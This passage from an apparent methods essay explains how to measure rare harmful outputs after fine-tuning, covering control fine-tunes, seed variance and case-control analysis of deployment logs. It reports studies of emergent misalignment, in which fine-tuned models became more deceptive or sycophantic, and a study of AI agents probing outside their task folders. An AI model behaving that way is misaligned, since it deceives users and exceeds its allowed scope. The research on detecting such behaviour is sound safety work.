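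*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt tuning with eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. When the best prompt was scored on the same questions used to choose it, its score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method. In 67 of 176 comparisons, this scoring also led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. The paper's own method, which repeatedly chooses on one half of the questions and scores on the other, was wrong in 9. This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the reference value uses the paper's own selection rule, which weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally. The best prompt may score above the reference partly because it really is better than the others.

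These studies measured accuracy on ordinary tasks. Rare harmful outputs should be more vulnerable to regression to the mean, because their counts are so small that noise makes up most of the variation between results.

### Agents that search for differences

Auditing agents select in both ways, since they look for prompts on which two models differ and for the most striking behaviour on those prompts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a simple one. For at most 10 turns, the agent writes prompts, requests up to five answers to each from both models, and decides what to try next. The team instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and ran it from 50 different starting prompts for each pair of models. One finding was that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so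 only when the user mentioned self-harm.

With only five answers per model, large differences can arise by chance. If a feature has a 50% chance of appearing in any answer, the counts for two identical models will differ by three or more in 11% of comparisons, and an agent that looks at many features on many prompts has many chances to find such a difference. The team therefore tested the agent on pairs of identical models, where every reported difference is false, and found a generally low rate of false reports. It expects to lower that rate substantially by having one agent run propose differences and a separate run check them.

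Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for differences between models on 1,000 WildChat prompts, then had a judge check each proposed difference on 500 others. One hypothesis was that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave unethical or dangerous advice more often than the original. The judge found a difference of this kind on 17 of the 500 held-out prompts (3.4%), and the fine-tuned model was worse every time. This is strong confirmation of a fairly uncommon behaviour. But a shift that affected 6 answers in 10,000 would appear on average 0.6 times in the first 1,000 prompts and 0.3 times in the other 500, so the method would usually miss it. Agents and searches like these are useful for suggesting what to count, but measuring it then requires a much larger sample.

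### Remedies and their costs

The basic remedy is to separate discovery from confirmation. The tester searches one set of prompts, writes down the suspected behaviour, the kind of prompt that triggers it and the judge's instructions, and then tests this on new prompts. The final estimate excludes the discovery answers, so the confirmation sample has to be large enough on its own. Detecting a rise from 3 to 9 in 10,000 takes about 26,000 answers per model. Splitting a small sample is a poor substitute. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose the best rewrite on half of the selection questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions in all, systems using this rule ended 1.6 points behind those that accepted every apparent improvement, a difference that could be chance.

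If no new prompts are available, the tester should draw fresh answers to the selected ones. The model whose failures determined the selection must answer again, and rerunning both models also protects against changes in the software or judge. This takes little compute. In the example, 20 new answers from each model to each of the 182 prompts come to 7,280 answers. Fresh answers remove the bias from chance failures in the first run, but the prompts still overrepresent the weak spots of the model used to select them.

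Choosing prompts on which a third model failed avoids favouring either the base or the fine-tuned model, provided that the third model is not more closely related to one of them. OpenAI's fairness test in the GPT-5.4 system card does this by comparing newer models on more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by 10. The comparison between the newer models is sounder than the estimated rate for ordinary traffic, because the right divisor may differ from model to model. However, the third model may not share a weakness that fine-tuning introduced, and prompts chosen from its failures would then miss that weakness.

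The symmetric alternative is to keep every prompt on which either model failed, after equal numbers of answers from both. This requires running both models on the whole pool, and the comparison is fair only if their failures are spread similarly across prompts. Suppose the base model always fails on one prompt, and the fine-tuned model fails 1% of the time on each of 100 others. Their overall rates are equal, but with 20 answers per prompt, the selection will include the base model's one bad prompt and only about 18 of the fine-tuned model's 100. On fresh answers to the selected prompts, the base model will therefore look more than five times as harmful.

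To estimate the overall rate, the tester therefore needs a random set of prompts, chosen without regard to their results. This remedy takes the most evaluations when harm is rare. The tester can reduce the number needed by measuring the selected prompts and the rest of the pool separately, then weighting each group by its size. Suppose discovery picks out 100 of 10,000 prompts, and 3% of fresh answers to them are harmful. They contribute 3 in 10,000 to the overall rate. If 10,000 fresh answers to randomly drawn prompts from the rest contain nothing harmful, the rest could still contribute up to another 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, so most of the uncertainty comes from the prompts that looked safe. A small random set can still expose a large bias. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unselected questions took a tenth as many evaluations as the search.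 It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, although the remaining error was still as large as a typical gain.

Shrinking the estimates with B needs no new answers, but it needs the full first-round results, including the prompts that never failed, to estimate ρ. Shrinkage also corrects the average better than individual cases. When Hu and Tang shrank the reported gains in 151 runs, the overall bias nearly disappeared, but the average error for individual model-task combinations still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. With only 3 or 9 harmful answers, any estimate of ρ is mostly guesswork, so shrinkage is better for deciding which prompts to test again than for estimating the final shift.

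## Control fine-tunes: separating the data from the act of training

Even if fresh prompts and fresh answers establish that a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers more often than its base, the suspected training data may not be the reason, because training on almost anything may change the rate. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Mistral model on versions of two general-purpose instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five seeds, and for every combination of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the base. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes such losses of safety as common and strongly dependent on the task, and cites work in which 100 harmless examples were enough to make a model easier to jailbreak.

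Fine-tuning on harmless data can even produce the answers that define emergent misalignment. In their Experiment 2, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless datasets. One contained 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music, colours and architecture. The other contained 200 correct answers with a scatological theme, such as manure or medical stool samples. The two resulting models, mentioned earlier, gave misaligned answers in 5.88% and 4.52%, respectively, of their coherent responses to the eight standard questions. Gupta and colleagues compare these rates with the 4.01% an earlier study found after training on deliberately misaligned code. Their figures are rates after fine-tuning, not changes from the base model, and they depend on the judge. Still, a tester who found a 5% rate after training on insecure code, and ran no control, would probably blame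 the security holes, even though harmless data might have produced a similar rate.

### The dataset as an exposure

Medical researchers test a drug by comparing patients who took it with patients who took a placebo, rather than comparing patients before and after treatment, because many would have changed anyway. In a fine-tuning study, the suspected dataset is like the drug and the control dataset is like the placebo. The tester has an advantage over a clinical trial because they can train exact copies of the same base model on the two datasets.

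The shift then splits into two parts:

fine-tuned − base = (control − base) + (fine-tuned − control)

If the control data is harmless, the change from the base model to the control fine-tune is *benign drift*. The remaining change, from the control to the suspected fine-tune, is the effect of whatever distinguishes the suspected data from the control data. In the illustration, the rate rises from 3 to 9 in 10,000. If a control fine-tune also ends up at 3, the suspected data accounts for the whole rise. If the control ends up at 7, the suspected data accounts for only 2 of the 6 extra harmful answers. By the earlier sample-size formula, telling 7 from 9 takes about 314,000 answers per model, compared with 26,000 for telling 3 from 9.

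### Choosing the control

Different controls rule out different explanations, so a tester may need several.

| Control data | What it shares with the suspected fine-tune | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, harmless answers | Topic, format, amount of training | Whether the harmful answers matter |
| Unrelated harmless data | Amount and method of training | How far ordinary training moves the rate |
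| Same harmful answers, acceptable context | The answers themselves | Whether the reason for giving them matters |
| The base model's own answers | Prompts and method of training | Whether training has an effect when there is little new to learn |

Dubiński and colleagues describe two control fine-tunes that Betley and colleagues used in the original study of emergent misalignment. The "secure" dataset paired coding requests with secure code. The "educational" dataset kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned, so training on code, even insecure code, was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that security holes imply a malicious assistant only when the user didn't request them.

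However, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset misbehaved when the questions looked like class material. Controls therefore have to answer the near set as well as the standard questions. Controls may also behave differently across base models, since GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the same framing.

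Matching a control dataset to the one it is compared with is harder than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues say the secure dataset uses the same prompts as the insecure one, but Domingues and colleagues report that the two share less than 5% of their prompts, so the secure dataset controls only for topic and format.

The same writer should also produce the answers in both the control set and the suspected set. Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Its harmfulness score was much lower than after training on the datasets' original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was lower than the base model's. Most of the drift therefore came from new content, not from training itself. This suggests that a control will understate the drift if the base model wrote its answers while someone else wrote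 the suspected ones. The answers in both sets should be of similar length, and the two runs should use the same number of examples, passes through the data and learning rate.

Training data that looks harmless can also change the measured behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on advice that is sound in one setting and tested them in another where it is not. After training on advice to keep and share research data, the models gave misaligned answers to 11.9–31.2% of questions about users' privacy, up from 0.2–2.4%. After training on selecting farm animals by sex, they gave misaligned answers to 29.2–51.1% of questions about gender equality, up from 0.6–3.4%. On the eight standard emergent-misalignment questions, no model exceeded 2.0%. Both datasets would pass a content filter, but each would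 be a bad control for a study of the behaviour it affects. Using several unrelated control datasets reduces the risk that one of them distorts the comparison.

### Matched controls in EMERGE

The largest set of matched controls comes from EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and trained a control for each of the 104 fine-tunes. For every dataset except insecure code, which was excluded for the reason just given, the control used the same prompts with harmless answers.

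The evaluation covers eight behaviours with 3,202 items, each assigned to one of 15 subject areas. A model never answers items from the area it was trained on. Otherwise, a model trained on insecure code would count as broadly misaligned for writing malware, which is close to what it learned to do. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour after this filtering, the evaluation omits that behaviour for that dataset.

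The table shows the average headroom-normalised shifts for five behaviours and for all eight together. CBRN means help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Behaviour | Suspected data | Matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
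| CBRN | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| All eight | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

The control models barely changed on average, which is strong evidence that the harmful answers caused most of the shift. This also rules out the possibility that the test prompts provoke bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model. But harmless training did make the models noticeably less deceptive, so comparing only with the base model understates how much the harmful answers increased deception.

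Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code had an average shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues treat this as a possible confound, because some of the model's shift after training on insecure code may come from training on code in general.

EMERGE also found that the eight-question misalignment rate tracked the overall size of the shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but missed large differences in individual behaviours. Among the 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical eight-question rates, the largest gap on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics gave a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but raised deception by 0.31. A tester who compares a suspected fine-tune with its control on the eight questions alone could therefore find no difference between two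 models that behave quite differently.

The main weakness is that Domingues and colleagues trained each model on each dataset only once. Their confidence intervals are very narrow (0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B's average shift, for example), but they account only for variation from the choice of test items. The result of a second training run could easily fall outside them. The paper is also inconsistent about whether each control shared its partner's seed, but this is a lesser problem because the same seed applied to different data still leads to a different model.

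### How much drift is ordinary

One control fine-tune gives one estimate of benign drift. Several give a spread, which shows how unusual the suspected fine-tune really is. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, turned this into a rule. They wanted to predict from a dataset which failures it would cause, and so needed a consistent way to decide whether a failure had occurred. For each of 16 kinds of failure, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each, and drew 20 answers per question from each model before and after fine-tuning. A failure counts as having emerged only if the shift passes two gates:

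1. A paired Wilcoxon test across the 200 questions gives a one-sided p-value below 0.05. The test ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises outrank the falls.
2. The average shift exceeds a floor calculated from harmless fine-tunes of the same model:

floor = mean benign drift + K · (standard deviation of benign drift)

The drift comes from six fine-tunes on factual questions and answers about education, health, geography, law, astronomy and music theory. The second gate is needed because, with 200 paired questions, a shift of about half a percentage point can be statistically significant, and harmless training can easily cause a shift that large.

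Chen and colleagues choose K separately for each model. They split the six harmless fine-tunes into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, each time calculating the floor from one group and counting false alarms in the other. K is the smallest value on a grid from 0.1 to 16 that keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below 5%. They estimate the false-alarm rate on new harmless data at 0.76%. This K should be cautious, because a floor calculated from three fine-tunes is less reliable than one calculated from six. If drift is normally distributed, keeping false alarms at 5% for one behaviour requires a K of about 3.4 with three harmless fine-tunes and about 2.2 with six.

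The base model's rate appears in both the shift and the mean drift, so it cancels out of the second gate, which therefore compares the suspected fine-tune with the harmless ones. The table applies this gate to the illustration with K = 3 and two invented sets of harmless fine-tunes, each model giving 10,000 answers.

| Harmful answers from six harmless fine-tunes | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest count the gate rejects | Suspected fine-tune, with 9 |
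|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 7 | Passes |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12 | 6 | 3.8 | 17 | Fails |

In the first case, the fine-tuned model stands out from those fine-tuned on harmless data but would still fail the first gate, because the exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.073 for 9 against 3. Collecting more answers could settle whether it differs from the base model. In the second case, more answers might make the difference from the base model highly significant, but fine-tuning on two of the six harmless datasets produced an increase at least as large.

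A floor in units of drift lets some very small shifts through. For models that harmless training hardly affects, the floor is close to zero, and 15% of the failures that emerged after training on other data involved an average shift of less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues checked these by simulating new answers from the measured rates. Four such cases in their test set were so close to the border that their labels flipped in 32% of simulations with 20 answers per question, but never with 80. This is limited reassurance, because the simulation treats the measured rates as true, so simulating more answers is bound to reproduce the original label even if the original shift was due to chance. Chen and colleagues also tried requiring a shift of at least one percentage point, which removed 5 of 95 emerged failures from the test set and hardly changed how well their method predicted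 the rest.

Six harmless fine-tunes is a small number of controls. Drug safety researchers call the same idea an *empirical null distribution*, and the paper that introduced it used 37 control drugs in one application and 67 in another, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026). When Chen and colleagues dropped the health dataset and recalculated the floors, 8 of 426 labels changed, all from "not emerged" to "emerged". Their harmless data also differs from the suspected data in authorship. GPT-5.4 drafted the harmless factual answers, while GPT-4o drafted the answers designed to cause failures, so the floor may miss drift that comes from the drafting model's style. Where resources allow, a tester should use harmless datasets that resemble the suspected one in format and authorship.

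### Varying the dose

If the suspected examples cause the harmful outputs, training on more of them should usually produce more harmful outputs. Epidemiologists call this a *dose-response* relationship, and there are two ways to test for it.

One design keeps the size of the dataset fixed and swaps harmless examples for harmful ones. Chen and colleagues replaced 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in two real training collections. The share of emergent failures rose slightly as they added sycophantic examples to one of them, UltraChat. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varies the share of incorrect answers in coding, finance, health and legal data. A second design, used in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), keeps the harmful examples fixed and varies the amount of harmless data.

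One design fixes the size of the dataset, so with 1,000 examples, going from 10% to 50% harmful raises the number of harmful examples from 100 to 500. The other fixes the number of harmful examples, so diluting 500 of them from 50% to 10% increases the dataset from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, and the amount of training with it. If the harm depends on the number of harmful examples, it should rise with their share in the first design and stay roughly flat in the second. If it depends on their share, it should rise with the share in both.

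In either design, the zero-dose point should be a fine-tune on the harmless examples alone. If it were the base model instead, every other point would include drift from benign fine-tuning that the zero-dose point lacks, and the resulting jump from zero to the first dose would look like an effect of the harmful data.

The dose-response curve may bend for several reasons. The rate can level off once the model has fully learned the behaviour. It can also stay flat and then jump, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites evidence that safety can fail abruptly instead of declining smoothly. At high doses, the rate can fall because of how the judge scores answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes the lower misalignment of code-trained models partly to their tendency to answer in code, which the judge doesn't count as misaligned. In the mixtures that Dubiński and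 colleagues tested, some questions drew the most misaligned answers at an intermediate dose. A bend is therefore weak evidence against a causal effect, though a steady rise is good evidence for one.

Bends in the dose-response curve are a particular problem for rare harms. If 1% of a dataset is suspect, training at 25% and 50% makes harmful answers common enough to count, but extending the line back down to 1% works only if the curve has no threshold in between. The high-dose runs can show that the suspect examples are capable of causing harm, but measuring the real dataset's effect requires training on it.

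### Why more answers stop helping

Two training runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models, and the difference can be large. The widest spread Fraser and colleagues found across five Llama models that differed only in their seed was in harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. With 440 prompts, randomness in the answers alone would typically produce a range of about 0.05 at most. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a system prompt asking for humour in role-play led some models to identify as Hitler 90% of the time and others never.

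What the tester has to replicate depends on the claim. To show that one particular model is more harmful than its base, it is enough to collect more answers from those two models. To show that a *dataset* makes models more harmful, the tester needs several models trained on it, because all the answers from one model share whatever luck that training run had. With s training runs and n independent answers from each, the variance of the dataset's estimated rate is

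variance = V / s + R(1 − R) / (s · n)

V is the variance of the true rate between seeds, and R is the average rate. Increasing n shrinks only the second term.

Suppose models fine-tuned on the suspected dataset produce harmful outputs at an average rate of 9 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 3 in 10,000 between seeds. The table shows the standard error of the estimated rate.

| Training runs | Answers from each | Total answers | Standard error (per 10,000) |
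|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.3 |

Increasing the sample from 100,000 to a million answers from one model barely reduces the error, while spreading 100,000 answers over ten models more than halves it. A tester who took a million answers from one model and ignored the variation between training runs would also calculate a standard error of 0.3 in 10,000, a tenth of the real figure.

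The same applies to the control. Suppose its average rate is 3 in 10,000, with a standard deviation between seeds of 1 in 10,000. With one run on each dataset and a million answers from each model, the true difference of 6 in 10,000 is about 1.9 standard errors. With ten runs on each dataset and 10,000 answers from each model, it is about 4 standard errors.

To estimate V, the tester takes the variance of the measured rates across runs and subtracts the part that comes from random answers. For rare harms, random answers give the count a variance about equal to its average. If five runs give 4, 7, 7, 12 and 15 harmful answers in 10,000, the average is 9 and the variance is 19.5. Subtracting 9 leaves 10.5, so the standard deviation between seeds is about 3.2 in 10,000. But five runs give only a rough estimate. Even if all five models had the same true rate, their counts would be at least this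 spread out 7% of the time.

How to divide a budget depends on the relative costs. If one training run costs as much as c answers, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

n = √( c · R(1 − R) / V )

In the example, R(1 − R)/V is about 10,000. If a training run costs as much as 40,000 answers, the best plan is to sample about 20,000 answers from each model and do as many training runs as the budget allows.

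The final comparison should treat each run as one observation. A permutation test is a simple way to do this. It calculates how often randomly relabelling the runs as "suspected" or "control" would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. With three runs on each dataset, there are only 20 ways to relabel them, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, however many answers the tester collects. With four runs on each, the minimum is about 0.03.

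### Outcomes that should stay put and outcomes that must move

Control datasets vary the training. The tester can also check the measurement by adding outcomes whose behaviour is known in advance.

Bots and colleagues give two conditions for a *negative control outcome*. The exposure, here the suspected data, must not cause it, and it must be open to the same biases as the outcome under study. If a tester thinks that training on insecure code has increased violent advice, a reasonable negative control would be the share of ordinary cooking answers that the same judge flags. If the judge mistakes the new model's style for harm, it should flag more cooking answers too. An arithmetic score would fail the second condition because no judge is involved, though it is useful for detecting lost ability.

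The check also has to be sensitive enough to detect small errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flags an extra 6 in 10,000 answers from the fine-tuned model, a check with 500 cooking questions will show none of those extra flags 74% of the time.

With language models, it is hard to be sure that the first condition holds, because all behaviour depends on the same parameters. When Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on descriptions of risky behaviour, misaligned answers about privacy rose from 2.4% to 13.0%. Physical safety looks like a clean negative control in another of their experiments, where they trained Qwen3-4B on selecting farm animals by sex. Misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6% to 34.4%, while those on physical safety went from 6.9% to 6.3%. If emergent misalignment has spread to recipes, the extra flags on cooking answers are real, so people should read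 the flagged answers before the tester blames the judge.

Bots and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance how large a change can be and still count as no change. Even then, an unchanged outcome does not prove that the measurement is sound because, according to *Negative controls*, biases in opposite directions can cancel.

A *positive control outcome* is an outcome that must change if the training worked and the test can detect its effects. For example, a model trained on insecure code should write insecure code. EMERGE includes datasets that teach sycophancy and hallucination directly, and Domingues and colleagues report those behaviours separately as positive controls for the models trained on them.

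Positive controls are most useful when the other tests show no shift. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001 across the 13 datasets. Domingues and colleagues confirmed that training had converged and that the trained changes were active during the test, but they suggest that their method may have had little effect on this model. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full set of parameters, and in this model it reached the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers. If such a model readily gives the bad answers it was trained on but behaves well on other topics, the training took hold without causing emergent misalignment. If it doesn't give them even on its training topics, it has hardly learned the data, and the lack of a shift elsewhere is weak evidence of what the same data would do under a stronger training method.

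## Case-control and replay designs for models already in use

A control fine-tune requires the base model, the training data and enough computing power to train on it. Sometimes the only evidence is logs from two deployed models, one fine-tuned from the other. The logs may hold millions of answers, but the two models answered different people on different topics, often in different months.

Such a difference causes *confounding* if it affects both which model answers and how likely the answer is to be harmful. This happened in the earlier role-play example, where a different mix of prompts alone raised the overall rate. Assigning users to the models at random would prevent confounding, but few logs come from randomized experiments. Counting user complaints adds more problems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw incident counts depend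 on how readily people report incidents and how much they use the systems, as well as on how often each use does harm.

### Starting from the harmful answers

Epidemiologists who study a rare disease often start with people who already have it, because they would have to follow too many healthy people to see enough of them fall ill. In a *case-control study*, they compare the past exposures of these cases and of controls, who come from the same population but don't have the disease. To compare two models this way, a tester takes confirmed harmful answers from the logs as cases and a random sample of harmless ones as controls, then looks up which model wrote each answer.

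Suppose the fine-tuned model gave N₁ answers with a harmful-output rate of R₁, and the base model gave N₀ answers with a rate of R₀. The tester collects a share s of all harmful answers and a share f of all harmless ones. These are the expected counts:

| | Fine-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | s · N₁ · R₁ | s · N₀ · R₀ |
| Controls | f · N₁ · (1 − R₁) | f · N₀ · (1 − R₀) |

Multiplying along one diagonal and dividing by the other gives

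odds ratio = [ R₁ / (1 − R₁) ] / [ R₀ / (1 − R₀) ]

The sampling shares and the traffic volumes cancel, leaving the odds ratio of the true rates. For rare outputs, this is almost the same as the ratio of the rates.

A case-control sample doesn't by itself give the rate of harmful answers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the fine-tuned model wrote 180 of 300 cases and the base model wrote 120, while each wrote 300 of the 600 controls. The odds ratio is 1.5. Harmful answers make up 37.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers in the sample, but only because the tester drew so few controls. *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* shows how to recover the rates of a rare disease by multiplying the ratio of cases to controls by the share of possible controls that were sampled. If the tester collected every harmful answer and 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones, the rates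 are about 6 in 10,000 for the fine-tuned model and 4 in 10,000 for the base model. A developer sampling its own logs knows this share, which medical researchers usually don't.

A developer with complete logs also knows how many answers each model gave, and could calculate the crude ratio without any controls. Controls are useful for facts that take a lot of work to establish, such as the topic of a conversation or the user's apparent purpose. In the example, the tester has to label 900 conversations instead of about 600,000. Controls don't reduce the work of finding the cases, because a person or a program still has to screen all 600,000 answers.

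The cancellation also requires s and f to be the same for both models. If a judge finds 90% of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers but only 60% of the base model's, the estimated odds ratio will be 1.5 even if the models are equally harmful. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a less obvious version of this mistake: comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the whole country. The patients are selected for seeking care and getting the right tests, as well as for having cancer. Comparing harmful answers that users reported with harmless answers drawn from all traffic has the same flaw. Drawing the controls from reports that turned out to be harmless would fix it, but the result would then apply only to users who file reports.

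How controls are chosen matters less when harm is rare. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) describes an invented population in which 22.5% of people fall ill. Sampling controls from those who stayed healthy gives a ratio of 2.43, while sampling them from everyone gives 2.00. At rates of 6 and 4 in 10,000, the two ratios differ by only 0.0003.

Epidemiologists developed this design for people, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on language models' answers. In the nearest work, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed 200 AI agents, built on nine models, through 18 tasks each. They recorded when an agent opened a file it didn't need and when it went on to probe outside its task folder. After adjustment for the model, the task and the stage of the task, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high once an agent had opened an unneeded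 file (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). But this was a cohort study, which follows everyone from the start. Every agent received the same tasks, and probing occurred in 18% of them, so the results give little indication of how well the case-control design would work with mismatched traffic or very rare harm.

### Adjusting for topic

The next step is to split the 900 conversations by topic:

| Topic | Fine-tuned cases | Base cases | Fine-tuned controls | Base controls | Odds ratio |
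|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 75 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |
| B | 30 | 45 | 100 | 200 | 1.33 |
| Both | 180 | 120 | 300 | 300 | 1.50 |

The overall odds ratio is higher than the ratio in either topic because topic A has three times as many cases per control as topic B and makes up two thirds of the fine-tuned model's controls, but only one third of the base model's. If the fine-tuned model had been just as harmful as the base model within each topic, its traffic would still have produced about 172 of its 180 cases.

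The *Mantel–Haenszel estimate* combines the topics without mixing them. Let a and b be the fine-tuned and base cases in a topic, c and d the fine-tuned and base controls, and n the total of all four:

adjusted odds ratio = Σ(a · d / n) / Σ(b · c / n)

The topic-adjusted ratio here is (28.6 + 16) / (28.6 + 12) = 1.10, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.48. The crude ratio's interval ran from 1.13 to 1.99, so a tester who ignored topic would have reported a significant rise that was mostly due to topic mix. A real rise of nearly half is still consistent with the data. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning did harm in topic B alone, where the interval runs from 0.79 to 2.24.

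The tester should classify each conversation by the topic of the user's first message. If the fine-tuned model steers harmless conversations towards drugs, classifying them by their final topic would put them in the drugs group, and adjusting for topic would then remove part of the effect under study.

### Matching and its pitfalls

The tester can *match* controls to cases instead of sampling them at random, choosing for each case a harmless answer on the same topic or from the same day. This makes the adjusted estimate more precise, because it prevents a topic from having many cases and hardly any controls. The analysis still has to adjust for the topic or day. In *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, Pearce (2016) gives an invented example in which an exposure doubles the odds of disease at every age. The crude odds ratio is 0.86, because most cases are old and old people are less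 exposed. Matching on age raises it to 1.68, but the analysis must also adjust for age to get the correct 2.00.

Matching makes the controls resemble the cases in exposure too. If most conversations on topic A go to the fine-tuned model, the matched control for a topic A case will usually come from that model as well, which pulls the crude odds ratio towards 1. Wan, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2024), in *Does matching introduce confounding or selection bias*, question whether this holds for exact matching. Testers can avoid the dispute by adjusting for whatever they matched on.

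Matching on something that almost determines the exposure wastes data. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, describes how matched sets in which nearly everyone has the same exposure reduce statistical power. If a developer replaced the base model overnight, all answers from any one day come from the same model, so matching on date makes it impossible to compare the two models.

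Matching on date works much better for a gradual rollout. In *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*, Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023) calculated odds ratios for an exposure that multiplies risk by a constant 2.5 while it spreads through a population over three weeks. In the fastest-changing example, with controls drawn as the cases occurred, the odds ratio was 2.31 when the analysis ignored time and 2.50 when it matched on time.

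### Logistic regression for rare events

Splitting the data works for a few topics, but adding language, country and conversation length soon leaves groups with no cases. Logistic regression adjusts for many factors at once by assuming that each adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds:

log odds of harm = β₀ + β₁ · (fine-tuned) + β₂ · (topic A) + …

The adjusted odds ratio for the fine-tuned model is exp(β₁). If the equation is right, case-control sampling distorts only the intercept β₀, and King and Zeng correct it by subtracting

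ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) · (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

where τ is the share of harmful answers in all traffic and ȳ their share in the sample. In the example, τ is about 5 in 10,000 and ȳ is one third, so the correction is ln 1,000, or 6.9. An alternative is to weight cases and controls back to their true shares. This is more robust if the equation is wrong, but the usual standard errors are then badly off.

King and Zeng also show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even with thousands of observations. By their rough approximation for a simple case, the intercept is too low by about 1/(2k), where k is the number of events. For the base model's 3 harmful answers in 10,000, that is about 0.17. They provide a correction, but it makes little difference in a case-control sample with 300 cases and 600 controls.

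They developed these methods for political scientists studying war, whose data contained 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of which were for pairs at war. They recommend keeping all the events and seldom collecting more than two to five times as many non-events, because additional non-events add little precision. In the example, the standard error of the crude log odds ratio is 0.143 with 600 controls. Five controls per case would reduce it to 0.129, and using all 600,000 harmless answers would only reduce it to 0.118.

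### Before and after, with an unchanged model

When a developer switches everyone to the fine-tuned model on the same day, adjustment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the date. This is a serious problem because rates can move more from week to week under one model than between successive models, as the Deployment Simulation study found. If a second model stayed the same throughout, the change in its rate can show how much the rate would have moved without the switch. Economists call comparing the two changes *difference-in-differences*.

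Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the rate of harmful answers rises from 3 to 9 in 10,000 when the fine-tuned model replaces the base model, while the rate for an unchanged model in the same product rises from 4 to 7. The estimated effect of the switch is (9 − 3) − (7 − 4) = 3 in 10,000, half the apparent rise.

This assumes that, without the switch, both rates would have risen by the same amount. If they would instead have risen by the same factor, the first rate would have reached 5.25 in 10,000, and the effect is 3.75 in 10,000. Data from earlier months can help decide between the two assumptions, but if the models' rates fit neither one in those months, neither is safe. The comparison also fails if the switch makes some users move to the unchanged model, because that changes the traffic to both models.

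The method needs a lot of data because all four rates are uncertain. By the earlier sample-size reasoning, detecting an effect of 3 in 10,000 takes about 200,000 independent answers from each model in each period.

### Looking for leftover confounding

All these adjustments work only for recorded differences. The negative control outcomes from the previous section, which the exposure can't have caused, can reveal some unrecorded ones. Bots and colleagues credit Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) with popularizing the idea in epidemiology.

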